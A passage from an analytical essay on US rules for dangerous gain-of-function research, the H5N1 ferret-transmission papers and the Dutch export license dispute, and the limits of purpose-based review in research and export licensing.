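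Two days later, the NIH stopped accepting new applications for work of this kind. In June it issued its *Implementation Update* (2025), a notice on terminating or suspending existing projects. The replacement policy was due in early September 2025 but came more than ten months late.

### What counts as dangerous

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for *dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research*. Work on a biological agent falls into this category if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

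- making the agent's harmful effects worse, which includes creating mirror organisms (hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules);
- disrupting a beneficial immune response to the agent, or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
- making the agent resistant to useful treatments or preventive measures, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
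- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
- generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent.

These are nearly the same seven kinds of experiment as in 2012. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), a summary for the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology, describes the change as a shift in focus from a limited list of regulated pathogens to the potential consequences of the research. That is correct about the pathogens, but the policy keeps the list of experiments.

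The condition about consequences must now filter research, as the list of agents used to. "Significant negative societal consequences" means substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. The examples include trade losses in an important farm commodity and a surge in hospital admissions that stops the health system from working properly. The harm can also come from an "information hazard", where knowledge of the results could itself be dangerous.

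Suppose a plant pathologist wants to study how a common wheat fungus becomes resistant to a fungicide, to help farmers keep the fungicide effective for longer. The fungus doesn't make people ill, and the older policies did not cover it. Under the 2026 definition it is a biological agent because it causes disease in a plant, and resistance to an agriculturally useful treatment is one of the seven outcomes. The remaining question is how much damage a resistant strain could do. If resistant strains are already common in farmers' fields, another one in a laboratory adds little danger. If there are none, the pathologist has to estimate what an escape might cost wheat growers, which requires agricultural economics as much as biology.

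A wider category, *potential DGOF research*, covers work that "could potentially result in" one of the outcomes and could have the same serious consequences. The government can fund this work once a review establishes that it is not the prohibited kind.

The policy defines "has the potential" to cover outcomes that people with relevant scientific expertise would generally expect with "a non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that an outcome will happen, but one they consider technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. The 2024 policy defined "reasonably anticipated", a phrase that had critics, in almost exactly the same words. The shift to a risk-based policy therefore left the standard of foresight largely unchanged.

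The ban begins at "substantial risk", which has no definition. Suppose experts agree that an experiment has a 10% chance of producing a listed outcome. That is surely non-trivial, so the experiment is at least potential DGOF research, but the government can fund it only if 10% is not also substantial. The export rules have a similar gap, since nobody has fixed the probability at which an exporter "knows" something. But an exporter in doubt can apply for a license, and no equivalent exists for research whose risk is judged substantial.

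It is also unclear how much benefits count. The opening section describes research whose benefits do not outweigh its risks and which nobody should undertake "in any circumstance". A footnote to the definition adds that some research will contribute to vaccines and other medical countermeasures, and that reviewers should weigh this benefit against the possible harm. A vaccine researcher could read the footnote as an exception to the ban, because it is attached to the definition of what is banned, but a cautious university lawyer would probably not rely on it.

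ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by the federal office for health emergencies, presents the new wording as a simplification, calling the earlier policies "complex and subjective" and the new one "a single, clear standard". Scientists are less sure. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news item carried by the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate decisions about which studies the government can support. The critics have the better case, because the earlier list of 15 agents, though too narrow, left universities little room to disagree about what was on it.

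Under its second category, international research of concern, the new policy also bars federal funding for life-science research in a country of concern, or elsewhere abroad by an institution or individual of concern. Officials must publish a list of these parties and review it at least once a year. The list works much like the Entity List in export law, because funding depends on who does the research, even if the experiment is harmless. For other foreign research that could pose a threat and takes place in a country without adequate oversight, the funding agency must assess the risk case by case.

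### From the laboratory to the review body

Review begins with the *principal investigator*, the scientist who leads the project. Before applying for federal money, the investigator must decide whether the proposed work is DGOF or potential DGOF research and sign an *attestation*, a written statement of the answer. The investigator must consider biological, physical, technological, informational and other risks. Every life scientist who applies, including the plant pathologist with the wheat fungus, must sign a negative attestation, which answers "no", or explain why not.

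If the answer is "maybe", the investigator takes the project to the university's *institutional review entity*. This committee must have at least five members with enough expertise in the life sciences to review such work, and none may have a conflict of interest in the research. The policy encourages universities to add people from the local community. The committee and the investigator together write an initial analysis of risks and benefits, which must be ready before the application is submitted.

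The U.S. Government had already asked for a committee of five in its 2024 policy. That policy let a small college use a neighboring university's committee or a commercial one, an option missing from the 2026 text. It also scheduled the committee's work later, after the agency had judged the proposal's scientific merit and was considering funding it. Most grant applications fail, so this timing would have spared committees much work on projects that would never be funded. The 2026 policy keeps part of this benefit by asking for a *full* assessment only once an agency is considering the proposal.

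The university's institutional contact for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research then certifies that the application is accurate and truthful. The contact does this for every federal application from an institution whose research has DGOF potential. The university separately attests that the investigator gave the right answer. A negative attestation therefore has two signatures behind it, although the committee does not have to meet to discuss the project.

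Funding agency staff review the attestations for all proposals under consideration and look for dangerous work that the applicants missed. If they identify a project as potential DGOF research, they request the full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must set out changes to the experiment that will prevent any DGOF research, along with safeguards such as cybersecurity, restricted laboratory access and advance notice to journals.

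By definition, this plan is *not* a plan for allowing "DGOF or potential DGOF research", yet the purpose of the procedure is to let some potential DGOF research go ahead. Most likely, the plan is meant to change a doubtful project until it is no longer doubtful. If so, reviewers mainly redesign experiments, whereas under the 2024 policy they could accept a real risk for a large enough benefit.

The agency sends the papers to the *independent third-party review body*, a single panel for the whole federal government. Its members are officials and experts in fields that include microbiology, clinical medicine, biosafety, cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement. Intelligence agencies, the police and the State Department can contribute information, so the panel may learn things about a collaborator that the university could not. The panel should make its recommendation within 90 calendar days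 of receiving the materials, "to the extent practicable". The 2024 policy gave agencies the same target with the same qualification.

"Independent" means mainly that the panel is separate from the university and from any single funder. The funding agencies set it up jointly, and some of its members are government officials. The panel makes recommendations to the funding agency, which makes the final decision. It must publish an annual report on its recommendations. This would be an improvement on the 2017 framework, under which the health department kept its reviewers' assessments private.

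Agencies can request a faster review, which should take no more than 30 days, when the benefits exceed the risks and the research either responds to a declared health or agricultural emergency or is critical to national security. The 2024 policy instead let a department head suspend review for all research on a particular agent for 180 days at a time. The 2026 approach is slower in a crisis but still requires a review of each project.

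After the work is funded, the university's committee checks at least once a year that the investigator is following the plan. If the work starts to look like DGOF research, the investigator must stop at once and, within 24 hours, notify the committee, the institutional contact and the agency. Export officials have less need of such a rule because a motor's capabilities do not change after it ships. Research review covers an experiment's results, which can surprise the people doing it.

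### Audits and penalties

This procedure depends almost entirely on the investigator's first answer. If a scientist signs a negative attestation and neither the university nor the agency objects, the project never reaches the committee or the federal panel. As a remedy, the policy allows the panel to "randomly review and audit up to 25%" of all negative attestations each year.

If the panel audited the full 25% at random, a scientist who made one false attestation in a year would have a 25% chance of being audited for it. With $n$ false attestations, the chance that the panel picks at least one is about $1-0.75^n$, or 68% for four. That would be a serious deterrent, but 25% is a maximum and the word "may" makes audits optional, so the panel could go a year without auditing anyone and still comply with the policy. An audit might also miss a false attestation. The policy does not say what an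 audit involves, and an auditor who only rereads the application will find nothing wrong if it leaves out the dangerous experiment.

The penalties are heavy by the standards of research policy. An investigator or institution that breaks the rules can lose current funding immediately and be ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. A violation by one scientist may count as a violation by the university, so the university has a strong reason to check what its scientists sign. Violators could also lose present and future funding under the 2024 policy, but it set no fixed period.

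Grant agreements must also state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. The term comes from the False Claims Act, the main American law against defrauding the government. Under that law, the government can recover three times its losses, and a private whistleblower can sue on its behalf and keep part of the proceeds. A technician who knows the professor's attestation is false could therefore have a financial reason to report it. This may be a better check than the audit, because the technician knows what happens in the laboratory.

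An investigator who fails "to recognize and report unanticipated DGOF research" can lose funding and be excluded for five years, just as one who lies can. The catch-all clauses in export law mostly depend on knowledge, so an exporter who honestly misses something subtle usually has a defense, and a stronger one than a scientist who honestly misjudges an experiment. Scientists' weaker defense and the vague definition of DGOF research will probably encourage them to declare harmless projects as potential DGOF research, which is safer for them but gives the panel more to read.

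### Designing an agent and making one

The policy treats computer work very differently from laboratory work. It applies to any proposal that includes plans to create or modify an agent that would meet either definition, even if the design came from a computer. It does not prohibit "purely computational" research unless a party of concern is involved, and this explicitly covers building models and software and using them to design new forms of biological agents.

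For work that stays on a computer, the prohibition therefore depends on who takes part, not on what they design. The natural reading is that purely computational work needs no review either, because both definitions require research "with a biological agent", meaning a microorganism, infectious material or a component of one, and a file describing a virus is none of these. There is some room for argument, because the exemption's wording is "not prohibited" rather than the stronger "not covered", and potential DGOF research is also not prohibited but still needs a review.

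The government gave no reason for the exemption in the policy, but there are some fairly good ones. A design on a computer cannot leak out of a laboratory and infect anyone. Somebody has to make the agent first, which takes materials, equipment and trained people that an institution can see and control. A rule that covered software would also reach a huge amount of ordinary biology, including vaccine design. The Congressional Research Service notes that some scientists recommend computer modeling as a safer substitute for gain-of-function experiments, so a heavy burden on modeling could push researchers back toward the riskier method.

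Screening orders for synthetic DNA is another checkpoint between the design and the organism. Many biologists order this DNA from specialist companies, and a separate national policy covers the screening. In November 2026, the NIH announced that by July 13, 2027, researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that follow the policy. From October 11, 2027, the same rule will apply to benchtop machines that make DNA.

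The argument against the exemption is that the policy's own definition of harm includes information hazards. A finished design can save someone else most of the work, and that person may have no federal grant, committee or attestation to sign. If the designer publishes the file, review at the making stage protects only against people who are subject to review. The 2024 policy went a little further by encouraging institutions to voluntarily assess computational research that could directly enable the design of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a new agent or toxin, and to plan how to share the results responsibly.

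The 2026 policy instead has the Office of Science and Technology Policy convene an interagency group to monitor developments where biology and artificial intelligence meet. This does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out. The policy leaves the export regulations in force, so a design that needs no DGOF review may still need a license before its owner can send it abroad.

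An AI solver would be on the exempt side of this line because it only produces designs. The exemption relies on a later check by somebody who can see what the user is building. That is reasonable for a virus, which is hard to make without a laboratory, but it offers much less protection when the solution is itself the harmful product, as with attack software.

### Work without federal money

All of these policies are enforced through grants. According to the Congressional Research Service, no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties governs laboratory safety and security. The main partial exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may possess, use and transfer certain listed pathogens and toxins. A company that pays for its own research on an unlisted organism is generally outside federal policy. This is a large gap, since a 2023 study by the consulting firm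 Gryphon Scientific estimated that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector.

The 2026 policy extends oversight to research without federal funding as far as grant conditions allow. A university with any federal life-science funding must check all its life-science research against the policy's definitions, including projects that a foundation or company pays for. Each year, it must report any DGOF or potential DGOF research among these projects to its main federal funder. The policy strongly encourages but doesn't require the university to stop the DGOF research. It only encourages institutions with no federal funding to follow the policy, and warns that ignoring it may affect their chances of getting federal money later.

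The U.S. Government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all DGOF research would take new legislation, and it leaves privately funded work to an interagency group. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a bill that Senator Rand Paul reported to the Senate in September 2025, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board with a binding vote on federal funding for high-risk proposals, whereas the present panel only makes recommendations. A privately funded laboratory could still go ahead without the board's approval.

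Canada regulates work with pathogens regardless of who funds it. Under the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, passed in 2009 and fully in force since 2015, companies and universities need a license from the Public Health Agency of Canada to work with the organisms the act covers, with a few exceptions. Working without a license is an offense. Applicants who plan to do research must also submit a plan for managing biosafety and biosecurity risks, and the agency asks them in its guidance to consider dual-use potential. The Canadian system therefore covers the private laboratories that the American one misses, but because it applies only to people who handle pathogens, it does not cover purely computational design either.

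### Whether the new system exists yet

The policy gave agencies 90 days to create the review panel and 120 days to issue guidance to institutions. Counted from July 20, 2026, those deadlines were October 18 and November 17. Cobb counts from the public release on July 28, which would make them October 26 and November 25. The policy separately gives agencies 180 days, until January 16, 2027, to issue implementation guidance. Universities have until the same day to set up their committees.

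The NIH doesn't appear to have met the November 17 deadline. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes for researchers, includes NIH notices issued as late as November 16 but still has the DGOF policy on its watchlist, with advice to institutions to keep monitoring agency guidance. The law firm Jones Day (2026) summarized the policy in a November 17 newsletter without mentioning any guidance, although the summary is too short for the omission to mean much. Other agencies may have moved faster than the NIH.

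Neither source mentions the review panel, so it was most likely late as well. It could exist without having attracted attention, but ASPR describes it as "public-facing" and the policy requires it to provide its members' names, so its creation should be easy to notice.

The delay matters in practice because the old suspension continues until the new system is ready. In *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the notice accompanying the policy, NIH told researchers that projects it had already flagged as potential DGOF research would stay paused until both the guidance and the review panel were in place. Some of these projects had by then been waiting about a year. The policy provides a way to find out whether they are harmless, but a scientist whose work was still on hold in late November 2026 seems to have had no panel to send it to.

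## Intended use, foreseeable misuse and dangerous outcome

Licensing officers and research committees both practice purpose-based review, but they mostly ask different questions. "Purpose" can refer to at least four things, and a request may look harmless on one of them and alarming on another:

- the *stated use*, which is what the requester says the result is for;
- the *intended use*, which is what the requester really means to do with it;
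- *foreseeable misuse*, which is what other people could do with it;
- a *dangerous outcome*, which is a result that is harmful in itself, even if nobody misuses it.

Stated use, intended use, foreseeable misuse and dangerous outcome each require different evidence. The requester writes the stated use on a form, so a reviewer only has to read it. The intended use is in somebody's mind, so a reviewer can only infer it. To judge foreseeable misuse, a reviewer has to predict what people other than the requester might do. Whether an outcome is dangerous is mostly a scientific question. Experts could answer it by studying the result, but in research the result usually doesn't exist yet.

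The same virus can raise worries about both misuse and dangerous outcomes. Biologists distinguish *biosecurity*, which concerns theft and deliberate misuse, from *biosafety*, which concerns accidents. A virus that leaks from a laboratory can kill people even if nobody had a bad purpose.

Export clauses mainly concern the stated and intended uses. The customer signs a statement of what the item is for, and under the knowledge standard the exporter's duty depends on how much it knew about the real plan. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, describes an EU measure from 2000 on technical help for weapons programs. The measure applied if the help "is intended, or the provider is aware that it is intended" for such a program, so the plan and the helper's awareness of it were separate grounds for control. Export officials also consider diversion, which is a kind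 of foreseeable misuse, but usually only for the shipment under review, and they don't need to consider what others might learn from an item such as a motor.

Research reviewers assume that the applicant means well. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB, 2012), which advises the US government, accordingly defined dual use research as biological research with a "legitimate scientific purpose" that somebody may misuse. A scientist who wanted to make a weapon would be breaking the laws that countries have passed under the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, and would be a matter for the police. The American definition of dangerous gain-of-function research does cover work that "seeks" a listed outcome, but "seeks" refers to what the scientist wants the organism to do, whatever the reason. A scientist who makes a drug-resistant strain to test new drugs is still seeking resistance.

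### Four cases

Suppose a factory that makes missile guidance units orders an ordinary water pump and says it is for air conditioning. A research committee would find nothing wrong, because the pump is harmless in itself and anyone who wants to misuse one can buy it at a hardware store. The danger lies entirely in the intended use. An exporter might detect the lie by noticing that the pump is far too powerful for the building, or might recognize the customer's name. End-user clauses go further and can require a license even if the pump really is for air conditioning, on the reasoning that what a customer usually does is evidence of what it will do next.

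Asking applicants about their aims is nearly useless when a benign experiment has a dangerous product. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive vaccine for mice reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even many vaccinated mice. An honest statement of their aims would have reassured any reviewer. A reviewer could have foreseen the problem only by asking what else the experiment might produce, and only if someone knew the answer.

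An honest buyer can also lose control of the goods. Imagine a rural hospital that buys ten ordinary drones to carry blood, uses them for a year and then goes bankrupt. The liquidator sells them to a dealer, who sells them to a militia. The hospital told the truth about its plans, so investigating its honesty more thoroughly would not have prevented the sale to the militia. Officials would learn more by asking who else in the region wants drones and whether the hospital can keep these ones from them. They can ban resale or inspect the drones later without implying that the hospital lied.

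The most awkward case is a set of goods or findings that are harmless separately but dangerous together. If one buyer orders the goods from five suppliers, the intended use of every item is bad, but no supplier sees more than a fifth of the evidence. If five laboratories publish separate findings that a stranger later combines, there isn't even a bad intention to discover when the laboratories apply for approval. Reviewing each piece more carefully helps very little, because the danger comes from the combination. Somebody has to keep records across requests and consider what the pieces make possible together.

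### The flu papers and the biosecurity board

Two papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus went through both kinds of review in 2011 and 2012. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced in September 2011 that his team had produced a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. He sent the work to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent a similar study to *Nature*. The US government had funded both studies. H5N1 was not spreading between people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it.

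Fouchier defended the work on public health grounds, and the official decisions that followed did not depend on doubts about his motives. American officials referred the papers to the NSABB in the autumn of 2011. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal power to stop publication or demand changes. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the papers only after removing certain details, and *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) reports that this advice was unanimous.

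The board worried about foreseeable misuse, but its remedy required judging users. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* explains that the cuts were meant to keep the details from people who would do harm, while scientists with a legitimate need could still have them. Someone would have had to decide which scientists qualified, which is close to a licensing officer's job. No system for doing this existed, and Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, later gave that as the reason his journal preferred full publication.

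In January 2012, flu researchers began a 60-day moratorium on this kind of work. It ended only in January 2013, according to *Gain-of-Function Debate*, a presentation by Koos van der Bruggen (2015) at a meeting on biological weapons. In February 2012, a World Health Organization meeting recommended publishing the papers in full. Fouchier and Kawaoka revised them, and the board met again on March 29 and 30, when it also had a classified security briefing and access to unpublished data on how the virus was evolving.

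This time the board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 in favor of communicating the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) made the second recommendation conditional on the paper adding scientific clarifications and including no additional information that would enable someone to construct a virus both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between mammals. The reversal was therefore less complete than the vote might suggest.

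Neither scientist's purpose had changed since December. The majority now believed the papers did not describe a virus with both properties, so nobody could use them to cause great harm in the near term. It also thought the data might help surveillance, and that other countries would resent the United States for withholding them. The six dissenters read the same revised paper by Fouchier and concluded that his virus appeared about as dangerous as the original strain. They also doubted that existing surveillance could spot a new strain in time for the findings to be much use.

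Twelve experts thus disagreed with six others about a dangerous outcome, even though the experiment was over and its authors could answer questions. A university committee has less to go on when it must judge an experiment before it starts. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) analyzes a two-day workshop in October 2024 at which 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers discussed that year's federal policy. One participant called the policy's wording "very open to interpretation" and to people's perceptions of risk. Another worried that two institutions would read the same rules very differently.

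Fouchier and two colleagues also argued for publication on the grounds that people with bad intentions did not need the paper, because others had already published the methods for creating similar viruses. This is the case of the harmless pieces. Enemark replies that besides releasing information, a paper gathers scattered findings into one clear account, which can otherwise take a lot of time and skill. But he also cites Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's research on weapons programs, which found that management and organization greatly affect whether people can use the knowledge they have acquired. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that a well-written paper is most dangerous in the hands of a competent group that lacks a plan, since an amateur might not be able to follow it.

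After 2012 the argument moved from biosecurity toward biosafety. Enemark cites an estimate by Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani of a nearly 20% chance that a scientist somewhere would be accidentally infected over ten years. Fouchier insisted that research had never triggered a virus pandemic. These claims are compatible because most accidental infections would not start a pandemic, but infection with a virus made to spread between mammals could easily start one.

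### The Dutch export license

Export officials became involved partly because of the board's caution. WGBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) reported that American and Dutch export controls applied to the drafts while the papers were on hold. The foreign experts at the board's second meeting could read the new versions only after both governments had issued special licenses. The experts received paper copies, which they had to return.

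The controls applied because the drafts were not yet public. Kimberly Orr, a biologist at the Bureau of Industry and Security, explains in *How not to “run afowl” of deemed export regulations* that most published fundamental research in the life sciences needs no American export license. An American scientist may therefore need permission to share sensitive results with three foreign colleagues, but not to publish them. Exempting publication makes little sense as a way to prevent misuse, though it protects ordinary science from censorship.

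The National Institutes of Health accepted the board's advice on April 20, 2012. *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012), from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, described this as the end of formal US opposition. Kawaoka's paper appeared on May 2, but Fouchier's was delayed until June 22 because the Dutch government had told him to get an export license before sending the revised version to *Science*. The dates come from a letter by the European Society for Virology (2015), which objected to the license requirement.

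The government relied on list-based control here. The EU's control list covered highly pathogenic H5 flu viruses and the technology for producing listed items. EU rules also counted an email to another continent as an export. Fouchier therefore needed a license to send the paper, whether or not anyone suspected him or the editors of *Science* of wrongdoing. He faced up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000 if he deliberately sent it without one.

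Once the list had triggered the requirement, officials had to decide the application. A licensing officer normally asks who the end user is and what that person will do with the item, but the end users of a journal article are its readers, and nobody can say who they will be. Dutch officials instead held a closed meeting in The Hague to discuss the benefits and risks of publication with scientists and security experts. Fouchier then applied under protest.

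Henk Bleker, the responsible state secretary, granted the license on April 27. Bleker (2012), in *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, told the Dutch parliament that he had taken into account the NSABB's positive advice and the American government's decision to follow it. In a statement, the ministry added that he had weighed freedom of research, health and safety. The Dutch licensing authority had, in effect, reviewed the research as a research committee would, relying partly on the advice of an American committee.

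Erasmus objected that it had not needed a license. The government rejected this in December 2012, and the case went to the district court in Haarlem. Fouchier's lawyer relied on two exceptions in the EU rules, for information in the public domain and for basic scientific research. On September 20, 2013, the court rejected both arguments. It decided that the study went beyond known methods, and took *Science*'s willingness to publish the study as a sign that it was new.

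The exception for basic research was a test of purpose because it covered work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The court held that producing an airborne virus was a practical aim, and that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), an interview with van der Bruggen, notes that Fouchier had elsewhere described the work as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. Stressing these practical benefits to justify the research made it appear less basic.

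In 2015, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal annulled the Haarlem ruling without deciding whether the research was basic. Erasmus had nothing left to sue about once it had applied for a license and received it, so the lower court should not have taken the case. (Enemark dates the decision to June 18, van der Bruggen to June 22 and Arms Control Law to July 15. Enemark's date is probably the most reliable because it comes from a law journal article.)

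In an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the Dutch government maintained that the ruling left its export control system in place. Van der Bruggen told Arms Control Law that scientists and their lawyer also assumed they still needed a license. A future challenger would have to go to court before applying or after a refusal. Neither court said what would have happened if Fouchier had chosen a journal inside the EU. He might not have formally needed a license, even though readers in any country could have seen the article within minutes.

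Enemark's main complaint is that the government had to choose between censorship and full publication. He proposes a permit for *targeted export*, which would let a scientist send the complete findings to named recipients who needed them. Licensing officers would again have identifiable end users, but the permit would do less to prevent diversion, since any recipient could forward the file. Enemark would also have the government send the findings to diplomats from every member state of the Biological Weapons Convention, which would avoid accusations of secret weapons work but give many more people a copy.

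The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences suggested a permanent commission that scientists could consult about security and politics during a project. The government declined in October 2014, saying its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that dual use is a wider problem than export control and that neither office is independent. The dispute over Fouchier's paper supports his first objection, because the experts who could assess the virus were mostly outside the export office.

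### The argument for judging purpose

The usual argument for purpose-based review is that harm is not in the item, so officials should judge the purpose. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. The same item can have a harmful use and a harmless one.
2. A rule that considers only the item gives both uses the same verdict.
3. The two uses should get different verdicts.
4. What distinguishes them is the purpose of the person asking.
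5. Reviewers can discover that purpose well enough, and cheaply enough, to do better than a rule about items.

The same motor or pump can clearly serve both legitimate and harmful uses. This is less clear for a virus that could start a pandemic, because keeping it in a laboratory is dangerous even when the researchers mean well. A rule about items treats both uses alike by definition.

Giving different verdicts on the same request is unfair to some honest people, who can get a different answer because they come from a country that officials distrust. Enemark describes a long dispute over such distrust under the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention's members promise the fullest possible exchange of biotechnology for peaceful purposes, yet many developed countries withhold some of it from developing countries for fear that those countries will not use it peacefully. A control list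 is crude, but rejected applicants can at least see that it applies to everyone.

The premise about what distinguishes the two uses is the weakest. Van der Bruggen accepts that danger depends on more than the item. Otherwise, he says, his pen would be a weapon, because he could stick it in somebody's eye. But his example is about circumstances rather than aims. He found research on H5N1 acceptable in Rotterdam, while the same research in Damascus in 2015 would have been "extremely problematic". A virologist in Damascus might have had the same aims as Fouchier, but there was a civil war and other people might have seized the laboratory.

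If the harm is not in the item itself, reviewers must also look at something else, which could be the applicant's plans, the site's security, the applicant's neighbors or what other people have already published. Judging the applicant's plans works well for the missile factory's pump, but it would not have stopped the hospital's drones from reaching a militia, and it would have cleared the mousepox experiment.

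### Evidence of intent

A more general objection to the premise that reviewers can discover a purpose is that nobody can observe an intention. A weapon designer and a hospital manager can write the same sentence on a form, and the designer knows which sentence the reviewer wants to see. Intentions also change, so even a reviewer who knew an applicant's intention on the day of the application might be wrong about it a year later.

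The standard reply is that courts judge intent from evidence and have never had to read minds. A jury may conclude that a man with a large quantity of drugs, a set of scales and hundreds of small bags meant to sell them, whatever he says about personal use. Export officials likewise infer knowledge when an exporter deliberately avoids learning the facts. The Biological Weapons Convention bans holding a germ or toxin if no peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease, would justify the kind or the amount. An inspector can apply this test without asking what anyone was thinking. A hospital can justify holding a tiny amount of a toxin that it uses as a medicine, but not a barrel of it. Enemark warns that many cases are less clear, because biomedical research is so large and varied that somebody can usually suggest a peaceful reason.

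The reply is correct, but a trial is a flattering comparison. Jurors look back at something that has already happened, with witnesses, seized documents and weeks to consider them. A reviewer has to predict what somebody will do, often from one form. How far a piece of evidence helps depends on how rare bad intentions are. Write $B$ for a bad intention, $G$ for a good one and $E$ for a suspicious sign. Bayes' rule then gives

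$$\frac{P(B\mid E)}{P(G\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid B)}{P(E\mid G)}\times\frac{P(B)}{P(G)}$$

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 orders, 100 are for weapons. A suspicious sign, such as a refusal to discuss the end use, appears in half of the weapon orders and 2% of the honest ones, so 50 weapon orders and 1,998 honest orders show it. An order with the sign is about 24 times as likely to be for a weapon as the average order, but about 40 of every 41 customers who show the sign are still innocent.

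This evidence is much too weak to justify a prison sentence and probably too weak to justify a refusal, but it is strong enough to justify a question, which is how the American red-flag guidance treats it. A second, independent sign that was equally informative would raise the chance of a weapon to about 38%, and refusing the order might then be reasonable. But a reviewer who required both signs would miss 75 of the 100 bad orders.

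Suspicious signs are also rarely independent. A new company may have no website, no credit history and no trained staff simply because it is new, so a reviewer who counts these as three pieces of evidence will be too confident. A licensing officer and a translator questioning a user can both make this mistake. The most useful evidence is expensive to fake, such as a working hospital that an inspector can visit.

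## How many cases are reviewed, and how long it takes

Visiting a hospital gives officials good evidence of what it will do with a motor, but they make very few such visits compared with the number of applications they decide. In the fiscal year ending in September 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security processed 37,943 license applications, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. The bureau approved 85%, returned 13% without a decision and denied 2% (580). The average application took 38 days. In calendar 2025, it processed about 30,500 applications, which took an average of 62 days.

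Officials return an application, rather than deny it, if the exporter has left out something crucial or if the export never needed a license. The totals also mix applications under list-based controls with those under catch-all clauses. In fiscal 2023, about a third of the applications (12,328) were for military items, such as aircraft parts, that had moved from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Control List. Officials denied only 42 of these applications.

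A standard result about queues, Little's law, gives a rough idea of how many applications are in progress at any moment. If officials finish $\lambda$ applications a day and each takes $W$ days on average, the number in progress in 2025 was

$$L=\lambda W=\frac{30{,}500}{365}\times 62\approx 84\times 62\approx 5{,}200$$

The same calculation for fiscal 2023 gives about 104 applications a day and 3,950 in progress. In 2025, officials were deciding a fifth fewer cases but had about 30% more in progress, which is still a tiny caseload compared with that of any popular AI service. Little's law assumes that applications arrive about as fast as they leave. If some sit undecided for a long time, the true number in progress is higher, because the bureau's average includes only finished applications.

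### The 90-day limit

Officials must decide an application or refer it to the President within 90 calendar days of registering it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 750.4 Procedures for processing license applications* divides this time into stages:

- The bureau has 9 days to check the application. It can then approve it, return it, tell the exporter that it intends to deny it, or refer it to other agencies, such as the Departments of Defense, Energy and State.
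- Each agency has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. An agency that wants a denial must give its legal basis, and one that misses the deadline counts as having no objection.
- If the agencies disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee has 14 days to decide. A dissenting agency then has 5 days to appeal.
- The Advisory Committee on Export Policy, whose members are at assistant-secretary level, votes within 11 days, and dissenters again have 5 days to appeal.
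- A review board chaired by the Secretary of Commerce votes within another 11 days. An agency that still disagrees has 5 days to appeal to the President.

These stages add up to exactly 90 days, so an application can go through all of them and still be on time, but very few do. In fiscal 2023, the Operating Committee reviewed 614 cases, or 1.6% of the total, and only 45 went on to the Advisory Committee.

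Specialist groups can advise the agencies during their 30 days. Separate groups deal with missiles, nuclear technology, and chemical and biological weapons. Each also considers unlisted items if the use or user raises concern. An application to export the servo motors for the unnamed drone maker would probably go to the missile group.

The clock stops while the bureau waits for the exporter to answer questions, or while the two negotiate changes to an application that officials intend to deny. It also stops while officials inspect the recipient before licensing, ask a foreign government for assurances about the end use, or consult other governments where an agreement requires it. Many of these steps reveal the most about a purpose. A thorough review can keep an exporter waiting much longer than 90 days without breaking the rule. If the bureau returns an application and the exporter resubmits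 it, the clock restarts from zero. The exporter does not get a license by default when time runs out.

An exporter who is unsure how the control list classifies a product can ask the bureau for an official answer. In fiscal 2023, the bureau took an average of 201 days to give one, more than five times as long as the average license took. The 3,700 requests it received that year presumably included many of the harder products, since exporters can classify the simple ones themselves.

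### What exporters report

Exporters describe far longer waits than the official average. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed American technology companies between January and March 2026. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* reports that 56% of respondents had average review times above 180 days, and 33% had averages of 300 days or more. Only 22% reported averages within the 90-day limit.

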